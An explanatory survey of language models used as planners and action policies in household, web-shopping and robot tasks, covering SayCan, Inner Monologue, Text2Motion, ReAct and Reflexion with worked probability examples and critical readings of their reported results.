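# Language models as planners and action policies in multi-step tasks

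## How a language model can choose actions

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. On its own it produces only text. It can act when a program reads that text as a command, carries it out in a game, a website, a simulated house or a robot, and adds a description of the result to the model's input. Researchers call the combined system an agent. Depending on the design, the language model may rank possible actions, write a plan, predict an action's result, or make every decision itself after training on rewards.

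In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model trained only on text could write out the steps of a household chore with no further training ("zero-shot"). Much of the work in this area starts from that question. The model's plans read well, but a simulator could run almost none of them.

### A household task as a decision problem

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents a household simulator in which an agent reads sentences and types commands. The paper's opening example is the instruction to put a washed apple in the fridge. At the start, the agent reads a list of the furniture in the room. A prompt for the simulator in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) offers ten commands, including "go to", "take", "open" and "clean". If the apple is on the countertop, the agent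 can complete the task in seven commands: go to the countertop, take the apple, go to the sink, clean the apple, go to the fridge, open it, and put the apple in.

The state is the full condition of the house, including where every object is, which doors are open and whether the apple is clean. An observation is the part of the state that the agent can read after a command. An action is one command, and a turn is one exchange of observation and action. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action. Suppose it is 1 when the washed apple reaches the fridge and 0 at every other step. An episode is one complete attempt, from the starting state to success, failure or a step limit.

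The agent never observes the state directly. The apple may be in a closed cupboard, and the agent can only find out by opening it, so an action can be worth taking just for the information it provides. Failures are also hard to interpret. If the agent tries to put the apple into a closed fridge, ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" and gives no reason. Shridhar and colleagues noticed that an agent that always picks its top-ranked command tends to repeat a command that has just failed.

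The standard name for such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, actions and observations, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for what the agent observes, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent's aim is a high expected return, the total reward of the episode with later rewards discounted:

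return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, success on the tenth action is worth 0.39 and success on the twentieth is worth 0.14, so succeeding in fewer actions scores higher.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats ordinary training of chatbots on human preferences as a limited case of agent training, in which each episode has a single step with one prompt, one response and one score. An agent's episode has many steps, and the agent produces two kinds of text. Some of it is commands that change the environment or fetch information from it, and the rest does neither. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes before or between its actions, is of the second kind. When the reward is for completing the task, a reasoning trace can contribute to it only through the actions that follow.

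### Policy, planner and world model

A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each possible action, given what the agent has observed so far. A language model serves as a policy when it takes the instruction and the history of the episode as input and outputs the next command.

A planner proposes a sequence of actions or subgoals (intermediate results such as "the apple is clean") before the agent carries them out. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes open-loop planning, which fixes the whole sequence from the starting state, from closed-loop planning, which chooses each action based on the states reached so far. In open-loop planning, the model has to assume a location for the apple because the agent hasn't looked for it yet.

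Plans usually consist of instructions much coarser than motor commands, and a controller, which is a lower-level program or trained network, carries them out. *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) writes the controller as π(a | s, g), the probability of action a given the current state s and subgoal g. In the visual version of ALFWorld, a controller turns "go to the fridge" into single steps and rotations.

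A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Given a closed fridge and the command to put the apple in it, a good world model predicts that the apple stays in the agent's hand. An agent can use these predictions to test a plan before acting.

The same language model can fill all of these roles if the prompt and the surrounding program are the only things that change. The effect of an error depends on the role. A bad choice by a policy wastes a turn, or makes the episode fail if the action is irreversible, while a world model's bad prediction can make a hopeless plan look like the best one available.

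### Free generation and its invalid outputs

The simplest way to get an action from a language model is to have it write one. Huang and colleagues tested this in VirtualHome, a household simulator with 42 basic actions. They gave the model one worked example and the name of a new task, such as "make breakfast", and it wrote the steps. Ten human judges decided whether the steps would complete the task. They accepted 78% of the plans from GPT-3, the largest model tested, but only 8% of its plans could be executed in the simulator. The judges accepted 70% of plans written by people, who had to use a graphical interface with a fixed vocabulary, so the comparison favors the model.

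Some outputs had the wrong form, such as "I first walk to the bedroom" when the simulator requires "walk to" followed by a place. Others used words outside the simulator's vocabulary, as in "microwave the chocolate milk", or were ambiguous, such as "open TV" for "switch on TV". A plan could also fail when every step was correctly worded, for example by taking milk from a fridge without opening it first. These are all failures of grounding, which means connecting a model's output to what is true and possible in a particular environment.

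Huang and colleagues translated the planner's phrases into steps that VirtualHome allows. They listed all 47,522 allowed steps and used a second language model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each phrase the planner generated, the program looked for an allowed step with a similar embedding, also weighing the probability the planner had assigned to the phrase. It added the chosen step to the prompt before the planner generated the next one, so that the rest of the plan followed from a step the simulator could run.

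This procedure raised the share of executable plans from 18% to 79% for Codex, a model trained on code, and from 8% to 73% for GPT-3. However, the judges' approval fell from 65% to 55% for Codex and from 78% to 66% for GPT-3. Some steps, such as "Brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", have no single counterpart among the allowed steps, and some plans ended early because the simulator lacked an action they needed. Executability is a poor measure by itself, since the small model GPT-2 reached 39% mostly by copying the example in its prompt.

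The more fundamental limit is that the planner received no observations of the house before or during execution. Translating its wording cannot supply missing facts, such as the apple being in the cupboard.

### Scoring a fixed list

The other way is to list the allowed actions and compute the probability the model assigns to each. This rules out malformed commands. SayCan, a 2022 robot system, used this method to rank a robot's skills. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) used it in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* to make a language model the policy itself, and then trained the model on rewards by policy gradient.

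A language model gives a probability for every next token. The probability of a whole action a, made of tokens w₁ to wₙ, after a prompt p is therefore a product:

P(a | p) = P(w₁ | p) × P(w₂ | p, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | p, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

These products do not add up to 1 over the list, since the model also gives some probability to other text. A softmax function turns the actions' scores into a probability distribution by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all the actions. Carta and colleagues use the logarithm of P(a | p) as the score. The exponential undoes the logarithm, so each action's probability is its P(a | p) divided by the sum of P(a | p) over the list.

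Suppose the agent is holding the unwashed apple and has three possible commands, with each word counting as one token. With invented token probabilities, "go to sink" scores 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18, "open fridge" scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and "drop apple" scores 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Dividing each score by the total of 0.35 gives probabilities of 0.51 for going to the sink, 0.43 for opening the fridge and 0.06 for dropping the apple. Each extra token multiplies a command's score by a number no greater than 1, so long commands are at a disadvantage regardless of their merit.

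The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the model has to process every candidate separately at every turn. This is manageable with six commands but impractical with 47,522. Some actions, such as search queries, cannot be put on a list at all. A valid command can also be useless. For example, "put apple in fridge" is on the list even when the fridge door is closed, and its score reflects how well the words continue the text.

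### Chain-of-thought prompting

A model can also write out its reasoning before giving an answer or choosing actions. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a prompt containing examples with the intermediate steps written before each answer. Asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6, a model given ordinary examples answered 27; given examples with worked steps, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. Eight such examples were enough for leading results on school mathematics problems, though only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more benefited. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes later work showing that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could produce the same behavior without examples. In the 2022 experiments, writing a row of dots instead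 of reasoning, or reasoning only after answering, worked about as well as no reasoning, so the benefit depended on both the content of the reasoning and its position before the answer. One of the 2022 paper's examples is a plan for a robot. Asked for something that isn't a fruit, the model first reasons that an energy bar would do, then lists the commands to find it, pick it up and bring it to the user.

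### The test environments

Six environments recur in research on these methods. They differ in what the agent can see, how many actions it has and how much its mistakes matter.

- ALFWorld, the home of the washed apple, has six types of household task and a standard test set of 134 games in rooms that the agent has not met in training.
- WebShop, from Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent types searches and clicks buttons to fill a written request and receives a reward only when it buys.
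- BabyAI-Text, which Carta and colleagues adapted from an existing grid world, describes in words what the agent can see and accepts six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle.
- Minecraft is an open-ended video game in which, by the count of Wang and colleagues, a diamond takes at least 13 subgoals in the right order.
- Blocksworld is a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time, with four actions (pick up, put down, stack, unstack); *PlanBench* (2022) made it a standard planning test for language models.
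- FrozenLake, in the version that Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake* page documents, is a grid of ice with holes, four moves and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal; on the slippery setting the player moves as intended only a third of the time.

### Why long tasks are hard

If each step succeeds with probability 0.95 and a task needs all N of its steps to succeed, the chance of finishing it is 0.95 to the power N. That chance is 70% for the seven commands in the apple task, 36% for 20 steps and about 8% for 50 steps.

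*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show that small gains in accuracy per step can allow much longer tasks. If p is the success rate per step, the chance of completing the whole task falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is about 14 for p = 0.95 and 69 for p = 0.99. A gain of four percentage points on a single step, which would look minor on a test of short questions, therefore lets a model complete tasks about five times as long at the same 50% success rate.

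The calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that one step's outcome doesn't affect the next, and that a single error ends the task. The last assumption doesn't hold in the washed apple task, where an agent that opens the wrong cupboard loses only a turn or two. It does hold for a fall into a hole in FrozenLake, which ends the task.

Sinha and colleagues tested the other two assumptions on a task that required no planning. The model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then one word per turn, and had to keep a running sum. Qwen3-32B, an open model answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of getting every turn right fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, later accuracy fell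 further, and larger models were no less affected. Earlier errors had little effect on models trained to reason at length before answering.

One error can thus lead to others, but it is less clear how far this holds in real agent tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that one model, Qwen3 30B, solved 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where independent errors would predict 33%. The average over all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the same formula predicts 34%, so on average the models did better than they would have if errors were independent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, treat independent errors only as a useful null model. They discuss a simulated vending business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into loops and rarely recovered.

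In theory, an agent that can repair its errors survives long tasks far more often. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give an illustrative model in which a sound run goes wrong with probability 0.03 per step, and a run that has gone wrong fails for good with probability 0.05 per step. Without repair, about 10% of runs have not failed for good after 100 steps. If the agent repairs a faulty run with probability 0.25 per step, the figure is about 60%. The information needed for repair is often available. They also used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and in 72% of them the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents notice such evidence and save the run.

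## Ranking a robot's skills by usefulness and feasibility (SayCan)

SayCan, a robot system built by Google researchers in 2022, uses a language model to score each action on a fixed list, then adds a second score for whether the robot could carry out that action from where it is. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, use the example of a spilled drink to explain why such a system is needed. Asked for help, a language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which doesn't help if the kitchen has none or the robot cannot operate one. Limiting the model to a list of the robot's skills rules out the vacuum cleaner, but "pick up the sponge" stays on the list even when the sponge is out of reach across the room.

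### The loop

Each skill has a controller that moves the robot, a short description such as "pick up the sponge", and an affordance function, which estimates the probability that the skill would succeed from the current state. Given an instruction, the system repeats five steps:

1. The language model reads the instruction and the steps chosen so far, and gives each skill's description a probability as the next step.
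2. Each skill's affordance function gives a probability of success from the current state.
3. The program multiplies the two numbers for each skill.
4. The robot runs the skill with the highest product.
5. The program adds that skill's description to the prompt and starts again, unless the winner was "done", which is on the list like any other skill.

Suppose the robot is far from the sponge when the user reports the spill. Using invented numbers, say the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3, while the affordance functions give them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot goes to find a sponge, even though the language model scored picking it up higher. Once the robot reaches the sponge, picking it up becomes feasible and has the highest product at the next step. In the real kitchen, the robot found a sponge, picked it up, brought it to the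 user and stopped.

Ahn and colleagues justify the product as follows, where i is the instruction, s the state and ℓ the skill's description:

P(progress | i, s, ℓ) ∝ P(success | s, ℓ) × P(ℓ | i)

Multiplying usefulness by feasibility is valid if the two are independent, which requires two assumptions. First, a skill that succeeds must advance the task with the probability that the language model gave it, regardless of the state of the room. Second, a skill that fails must contribute nothing to the task.

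Neither assumption is quite true. The language model gets no visual input from the kitchen. If a user asks for a snack and then gets one from a colleague, the robot still fetches another, because doing so is feasible and scores as useful based on the text. A failed grasp can also do harm, such as by knocking over a full can. Like any text probability, the usefulness score depends on wording. Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelling in a skill's name, or "a" in place of "an", could distort it.

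### Where the feasibility scores came from

The learned affordance functions are value functions, which predict a policy's expected return from a given state. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the expected return equals the probability of success. A skill that succeeds seven times out of ten from some state has a value of 0.7 there.

Ahn and colleagues trained the value functions by reinforcement learning in a simulated kitchen. They also trained a separate policy by behavioral cloning, meaning that it imitated recorded actions without using rewards. The recordings included 68,000 demonstrations that people gave by remote control over 11 months. The cloned policy succeeded more often than the reinforcement-learning policy, so the researchers used it to move the arm. The feasibility score still came from the reinforcement-learning policy's value function,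 so it estimated that policy's chance of success rather than the cloned policy's.

The paper's appendix shows that learned feasibility played a smaller part than the general description suggests. In the main tests, only "pick up" skills used a learned value function. Its raw outputs ran from about 0.2 for impossible to 0.5 for successful, and the program rescaled them to 0 to 1, so the 0.1 in the sponge example would correspond to a raw value of 0.23. Navigation skills got a score based on distance. The printed formula seems to contain a misprint, but its scale runs to 100 meters, so every spot in a kitchen would get about the same score. "Put down" always scored 1.0, because the language model already predicted placing after picking up. "Done" always scored 0.1, so that the robot could stop when nothing else was feasible.

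### The kitchen tests

The robot had wheels, one arm and a two-fingered gripper. It worked with 15 objects and 5 locations, in an office kitchen and in a mock kitchen where it had learned its skills. The language model was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and its prompt contained 17 example plans. Three people judged whether each plan would fulfill the instruction and whether the robot then fulfilled it, and two votes out of three counted as success. The last column of the table shows the results when the robot chose skills using only the language model's score.

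| Instructions | Number | Mock kitchen, plan correct | Mock kitchen, executed | Real kitchen, plan correct | Real kitchen, executed | Plan correct without value functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill ("let go of the coke can") | 15 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% | 73% |
| Abstract nouns ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 47% | 60% | 40% | 53% |
| Abstract verbs ("restock the rice chips") | 15 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 73% | 87% |
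| Spelled-out commands ("move the rice chips") | 15 | 93% | 87% | 93% | 47% | 93% |
| Varied starting states (can already in hand) | 11 | 64% | 55% | 64% | 55% | 18% |
| Crowd-sourced requests | 15 | 87% | 87% | 73% | 60% | 67% |
| Long-horizon ("throw away the apple and bring me a coke") | 15 | 73% | 47% | 73% | 47% | 67% |
| All | 101 | 84% | 74% | 81% | 60% | 67% |

In the planning results, the value functions cut the share of wrong plans from 33% to 16%, which supports a more modest claim than Ahn and colleagues' statement that grounding nearly doubles performance. Much of the gain came from instructions that started in varied states, where correct plans rose from 18% to 64%. One would expect a gain there, because the instruction "put the coke on the counter" does not indicate whether the robot is already holding the can. On long-horizon instructions, the gain was one plan out of 15.

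A second comparison is even less favorable to SayCan. The researchers let PaLM write its plans freely and matched each step to the most similar skill, much as the earlier VirtualHome study had done. This got 74% of plans right with no information about the room. The language model was still necessary, since the cloned policy completed none of the 101 tasks when it received the whole instruction directly.

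The language model caused 65% of the planning errors, and the affordance functions caused the other 35%. On long tasks, the usual error was to stop early, such as after bringing only the first of two objects. "Done" had a feasibility of only 0.1, so in these cases the language model must have scored it more than ten times as high as any remaining skill with a feasibility of 1. The feasibility scores did prevent an early stop in at least one run, in which the user had asked for two sodas.

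The robot also failed to carry out some correct plans. In the mock kitchen, it planned 11 of the 15 long tasks correctly and completed 7. When the researchers added skills for opening and closing drawers, all the plans in 21 trials were correct, but the robot completed only a third of the tasks, often because it had not pulled the drawer open far enough. The feasibility scores did not reflect this risk, because a hand-written rule treated every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer. Ahn and colleagues thought the system's main bottleneck was the range and quality of its skills.

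### Changing the language model

The researchers repeated the mock-kitchen test with FLAN in place of PaLM. FLAN has 137 billion parameters and extra training in following instructions. The share of correct plans fell from 84% to 70%, and the share of completed tasks fell from 74% to 61%. Ahn and colleagues presented this as the first evidence that a better language model improves a robot's performance without any change to its skills. PaLM and FLAN differ in both size and training, so the comparison does not show which property of the model mattered.

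A comparison within the PaLM family isolates the effect of model size better. With free generation and no value functions, the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters planned 38%, 72% and 74% of the instructions correctly, so increasing the size beyond 62 billion added little. FLAN planned 43% correctly under the same conditions. In the full system, FLAN gained 27 points and the largest PaLM gained 10, which suggests that feasibility scores help a weak planner more, though part of the difference may come from the switch from free generation to scoring.

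Both versions handled negation poorly, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple. Ahn and colleagues tried to fix this with chain-of-thought prompting. The model first wrote a sentence of explanation, and the program then scored the skills with that sentence in the prompt. When asked for a fruit-flavored drink without caffeine, the model wrote that it would bring the lime soda, and "find a lime soda" then scored highest. The paper shows a few such successes but doesn't report a success rate.

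### Feedback after a failed skill: Inner Monologue

SayCan does not record whether a skill succeeded. If the gripper closes without grasping the sponge, the program still adds "pick up the sponge" to the list of completed steps. The language model takes that list as input, so it favors "bring it to you" as the next step. The affordance functions use the robot's new state, but they only estimate what is possible next. Driving to the user is possible with or without the sponge, so the robot arrives empty-handed.

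*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) puts the missing information into the prompt. After each skill, the program adds a line reporting success or failure, and it can also list the visible objects. The planner can ask a person a question and read the answer. The kitchen version uses SayCan's value functions and PaLM, with no further training of the language model.

The experiment consisted of 120 trials, in some of which a person deliberately made skills fail. SayCan alone completed 30.8% of the tasks. Adding reports of success and failure raised this to 48.7%, and also adding the list of objects raised it to 60.4%. In the trials with deliberate failures, SayCan alone completed 12.5% of the simple manipulation tasks, and none of the drawer tasks or those that combined manipulation with driving. With both kinds of feedback, the robot completed 33% of the manipulation tasks, 44%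 of the drawer tasks and 75% of the combined tasks.

A trained image classifier produced the success reports, but a person supplied the lists of objects. The 48.7% figure therefore better reflects what the kitchen robot could do without human help. A simpler test with a fixed arm automated both. The arm had to finish a stack of blocks and sort food from condiments, with random errors added to its movements. It succeeded in 20% of runs when the planner received one list of objects at the start, and in 90% when it received new reports after every step.

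Most of the text in this "monologue" is observation, and little is the planner's own reasoning. In a simulated version, the planner also wrote down which parts of the goal it had achieved. Success at putting blocks into bowls of the same color rose from 56% with object lists alone to 82%. The prompt also gained new information about the scene, so the written reasoning may not account for all of the increase.

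Feedback also caused new kinds of failure. The robot repeated finished work after a false report of failure, and the planner missed the problem when a step was falsely reported as successful. In some runs, Huang and colleagues saw the planner ignore correct feedback and propose skills for objects that were not there.

### Checking a whole sequence: Text2Motion

Even with perfect feedback, SayCan's rule evaluates only the next skill. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot arm that has to put a blue box on a rack when the box is out of reach. The arm must pick up a hook, use it to pull the box closer, then pick up the box and place it on the rack. Whether the pull works depends on where the gripper holds the hook, but a score for "pick up the hook" reflects only whether the gripper will hold it.

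Text2Motion estimates the success of the entire sequence before the robot moves:

P(all skills succeed) ≈ Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Qₕ(sₕ, aₕ)

h is the number of skills, and Q is a value function that depends on the details of an action, a, such as where to grip. The first state, s₁, is the real one, and a learned world model for each skill predicts the later states. The program then searches for the details that maximize the product. In an example with invented numbers, gripping the hook at the middle succeeds with probability 0.95 and leaves a 0.2 chance of a successful pull, for a product of 0.19. Gripping it near the end gives 0.85 and 0.8, for a product of 0.68. A robot that optimizes only the first skill would choose the middle, despite the lower product.

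The language model first proposes several complete skill sequences, and the program checks them. If none reaches the goal, the program scores individual skills in the predicted state by usefulness times feasibility, as SayCan does, and adds the highest-scoring one. The model then proposes complete sequences that continue from that skill.

Lin and colleagues also changed how a plan ends. The language model first translates the instruction into conditions that a program can test, such as two boxes being on the rack, and the plan is complete when a predicted state meets them. In 120 simulated runs, this gave a success rate 10 percentage points higher than scoring a "stop" skill, which caused many of SayCan's failures on long tasks.

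A value function can give a high score in a situation unlike any in its training, such as placing a dish that the robot isn't holding. As another safeguard, Text2Motion compares estimates from several separately trained value functions and rejects a skill if they differ too much.

On six simulated tabletop tasks, Text2Motion succeeded in 82% of runs and the earlier methods in 13%. Lin and colleagues designed the tasks to include dependencies like the one between grip and pull, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary kitchen errands. The versions of SayCan and Inner Monologue in the comparison often completed more than half of the subgoals and then got stuck. Inner Monologue did about as well as SayCan, which suggests that scene descriptions do little to help a planner that cannot predict how its current choice will affect later skills. But to predict these effects, Text2Motion needs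 the positions of all relevant objects in advance and a world model for every skill.

### Planners and controllers in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's current robots keep SayCan's division between a planner that works in language and a controller that moves the robot. The planner is now an "embodied reasoning" (ER) model that takes in images as well as text. The controller is now a vision-language-action model, a single network that replaces the library of separate skills and, as Parada (2025) describes it, turns visual information and instructions into motor commands.

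In *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, Byrne and Xia (2025) describe the planner as a model that plans, estimates progress, and calls either an action model or developer-supplied functions. In the technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the action model also writes reasoning traces, so both models now produce written reasoning.

The next planner, ER 2, came out in July 2026. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it handles tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, tracks their progress, and corrects itself when a step fails. This builds Inner Monologue's feedback into the planner, which watches the robot's work directly and no longer depends on a person to name the objects. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* adds that the model can plan the next step while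 the robot is still moving and can direct any action model. The newest action model is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) introduced in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable.

Neither account of ER 2 describes a value function that scores every skill before the robot acts. This is probably because an action model accepts free-form instructions, so there is no fixed list to score. The reasoning model now judges whether a task is feasible. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark measures whether the planner can predict that a task is possible, ask a person for help when it is uncertain, and refuse unsafe tool calls from the action model. The July announcement doesn't include scores for this benchmark.

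This arrangement removes SayCan's independence assumption, because one model processes the instruction and the scene together. However, it may lose information about how reliable each skill is. SayCan's value function for picking up objects was learned from thousands of attempts at that skill. A reasoning model can detect that a drawer is closed and within reach, but still lack a good estimate of how often this particular controller fails to open it.

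Researchers still use explicit estimates of success. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation by a Text2Motion co-author, frames long tasks as estimating and maximizing the probability that a sequence of behaviors succeeds. Its chapter on language instructions is Text2Motion itself, so the dissertation is weak evidence that others have adopted the approach. It also develops monitors that detect an approaching failure during execution from inconsistent movements or stalled progress, without needing examples of past failures.

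## Writing out reasoning between actions (ReAct)

In *Inner Monologue*, most of the text between a robot's actions was feedback about what had happened in the kitchen. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had the language model write its own reasoning at those points, and the name combines "reasoning" and "acting". The method uses a prompt with worked examples and requires no training. It improved results on household tasks and web shopping, but later experiments raised doubts about whether the written reasoning was the cause.

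### Thoughts as actions

Let A be the set of commands that an environment accepts. ReAct enlarges it to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. When the agent picks something from L, it has written a thought. A thought changes nothing in the house, but it enters the context, which is the text from which the model predicts its next output:

next context = (current context, thought)

In ALFWorld, the agent writes a line beginning with "think:", and the program answers "OK."

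A thought cannot add facts about the house, since everything in it comes from the context or from the model's earlier training. It can still change the next command, because the model now predicts that command from a text that states the relevant point explicitly. The probability of action a in context c becomes an average over the thoughts t that the model might write:

P(a | c) = Σ P(t | c) × P(a | c, t)

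The set L is unlimited, so an agent would struggle to learn from scratch which thoughts are useful. Yao and colleagues relied on what PaLM, SayCan's language model, had learned from text. For each type of ALFWorld task, they added thoughts to three training episodes. In these thoughts, they broke the goal into subgoals, noted when a subgoal was complete, named the next one, and suggested where an object was likely to be. Each prompt contained two of these episodes, and the model determined when to write a thought.

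### A worked episode

Suppose the task is again to put a washed apple in the fridge, in a kitchen with a countertop, a sink and a fridge. An invented ReAct episode could run as follows:

1. The agent writes a thought that decomposes the goal: "I need to find an apple, wash it at the sink, then put it in the fridge. Apples are often on countertops, so I'll look there first."
2. It goes to the countertop and finds only a knife and some bread.
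3. It goes to the fridge, opens it and finds an apple inside.
4. This is a surprise, because the apple is already where it should end up. The agent writes: "The apple is in the fridge, but I haven't washed it. I need to take it out and bring it back."
5. It takes the apple, goes to the sink and cleans it.
6. It writes a thought that tracks progress: "The apple is clean now. The only thing left is to return it to the fridge."
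7. It goes to the fridge, which is still open, and puts the apple in.

The thought in step 4 matters most. Suppose the model would take the apple out with probability 0.4 if it wrote no thought, 0.8 if it wrote the correct thought, and 0.1 if it wrote "the apple is in the fridge, so the task is done". A model that writes the correct thought 70% of the time, and the wrong one otherwise, takes the apple out with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, so writing thoughts helps. If it writes the correct thought only 30% of the time, the probability is 0.31, and it would do better without thoughts.

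### The 2022 results

Yao and colleagues tested PaLM on ALFWorld's 134 test games, using six ReAct prompts for each task type. They also deleted the thoughts from the same examples and had PaLM produce only commands. The ReAct trials succeeded in 57% of games on average, ranging from 48% to 71%, while the best trial without thoughts reached 45%. BUTLER, an agent trained by imitation on about 100,000 expert episodes per task type, reached 37% in the best of eight trials. GPT-3 reached 78% with the prompts that had worked best for PaLM.

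The gap between ReAct's 71% and the 45% without thoughts depends partly on how one selects the examples in the prompt. The paper also lists the best score for each task type. Weighted by the number of games, these scores average about 75% for ReAct and 63% without thoughts, which suggests that different examples were best for different task types. Choosing the best examples separately for each type would narrow the gap from 26 points to about 12. The choice of examples had a large effect even in the original experiment, particularly when the agent wrote no thoughts.

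The paper reports two tests of whether the content of the thoughts matters. In the first, the researchers rewrote the thoughts in the style of Inner Monologue, so that they included only the current goal and subgoal, and not whether a subgoal was complete, which one came next or where an object might be. This variant had an average success rate of 48% and a best of 53%, although it beat ReAct on cleaning tasks. In the second, a person edited two thoughts in a failing episode, deleting a false sentence from one and adding hints to the other, and the agent then succeeded. This is a single example, but it shows that changing a thought can change the agent's later actions.

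On WebShop, ReAct bought a fully suitable product for 40% of 500 requests, compared with 30% when the model acted without writing out thoughts. An agent trained on 1,012 human demonstrations succeeded on 29%, and further training by reinforcement learning did not raise that figure. Expert shoppers reached 60%, and they looked at more products and reworded their searches more often than the model.

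Interleaving thoughts and actions also has drawbacks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles, ReAct answered 27% correctly even though it could search Wikipedia, while chain-of-thought prompting without search answered 29% correctly. The researchers examined 50 wrong answers from each method. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain-of-thought prompting. In these errors, ReAct often repeated the same thoughts and actions in a loop.

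Smaller models could not learn the ReAct format from a few examples. With 8 or 62 billion parameters, PaLM did worse on HotpotQA with ReAct prompts than with any of the three alternatives. Further training on 3,000 successful ReAct episodes made ReAct the best of the four methods at both sizes.

### Carrying lessons between attempts: Reflexion

A ReAct agent starts each episode with the same prompt, so it can repeat a mistake indefinitely. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory that persists between attempts at the same task. An actor, which can be a ReAct agent, makes an attempt, and an evaluator scores it. If the attempt fails, a language model reads the record of the attempt and the score, then writes a short lesson. The program adds the lesson to the actor's prompt and resets the environment, and the actor tries again. The memory holds one to three lessons, and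 the model's weights never change.

The paper's example is a task to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent searched six drawers, found the mug on desk 1, and then went to desk 2 to look for a lamp, although there was one on desk 1. After failing the task, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp. The agent didn't follow its advice about the order, which was unnecessary. Knowing the lamp's location helped because the room had not changed between attempts.

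With this method, a GPT-3 agent solved 130 of the 134 ALFWorld games (97%) within 12 attempts, 22 percentage points more than ReAct with retries but no lessons. This figure is not comparable to the 71% and 78% above, which allow one attempt per game, because an agent that retries a game already knows where some of the objects are.

The lessons depend on a signal that something went wrong. ALFWorld reports only whether the task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues wrote a rule that ended an attempt if the agent repeated an action with the same result more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. On HotpotQA, the program reported whether each answer matched the correct one. An agent answering a real user's question would not have this feedback.

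In programming tasks, Reflexion can lower accuracy when the feedback is poor. The model wrote its own tests, ran its code against them and reflected on the failures. On 50 hard Rust problems, GPT-4 solved 60% on the first try and 68% with tests and reflection. With tests but no written reflection, it stayed at 60%. With reflection but no tests, it fell to 52%, because it could not tell which programs were already correct and damaged some of them. Accuracy can also fall when wrong programs pass the tests. On MBPP, a set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion lowered accuracy from 80% to 77%. On HumanEval, another Python set, about 1% of the passing programs were wrong, and accuracy rose from 80% to 91%.

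Reflexion also needs a model that can diagnose its own failures. StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, solved 26% of HumanEval with or without Reflexion. In *Towards Autonomous Agents* (Dutta and Hsiao, 2024), one small model, Gemma 2 9B, both acted and wrote the lessons. In one game it kept looking for lettuce in a fridge that contained none. After every failure it wrote the same lesson, that it should have taken the lettuce from the fridge, and it never searched elsewhere. A plain ReAct agent had solved that game in 14 steps.

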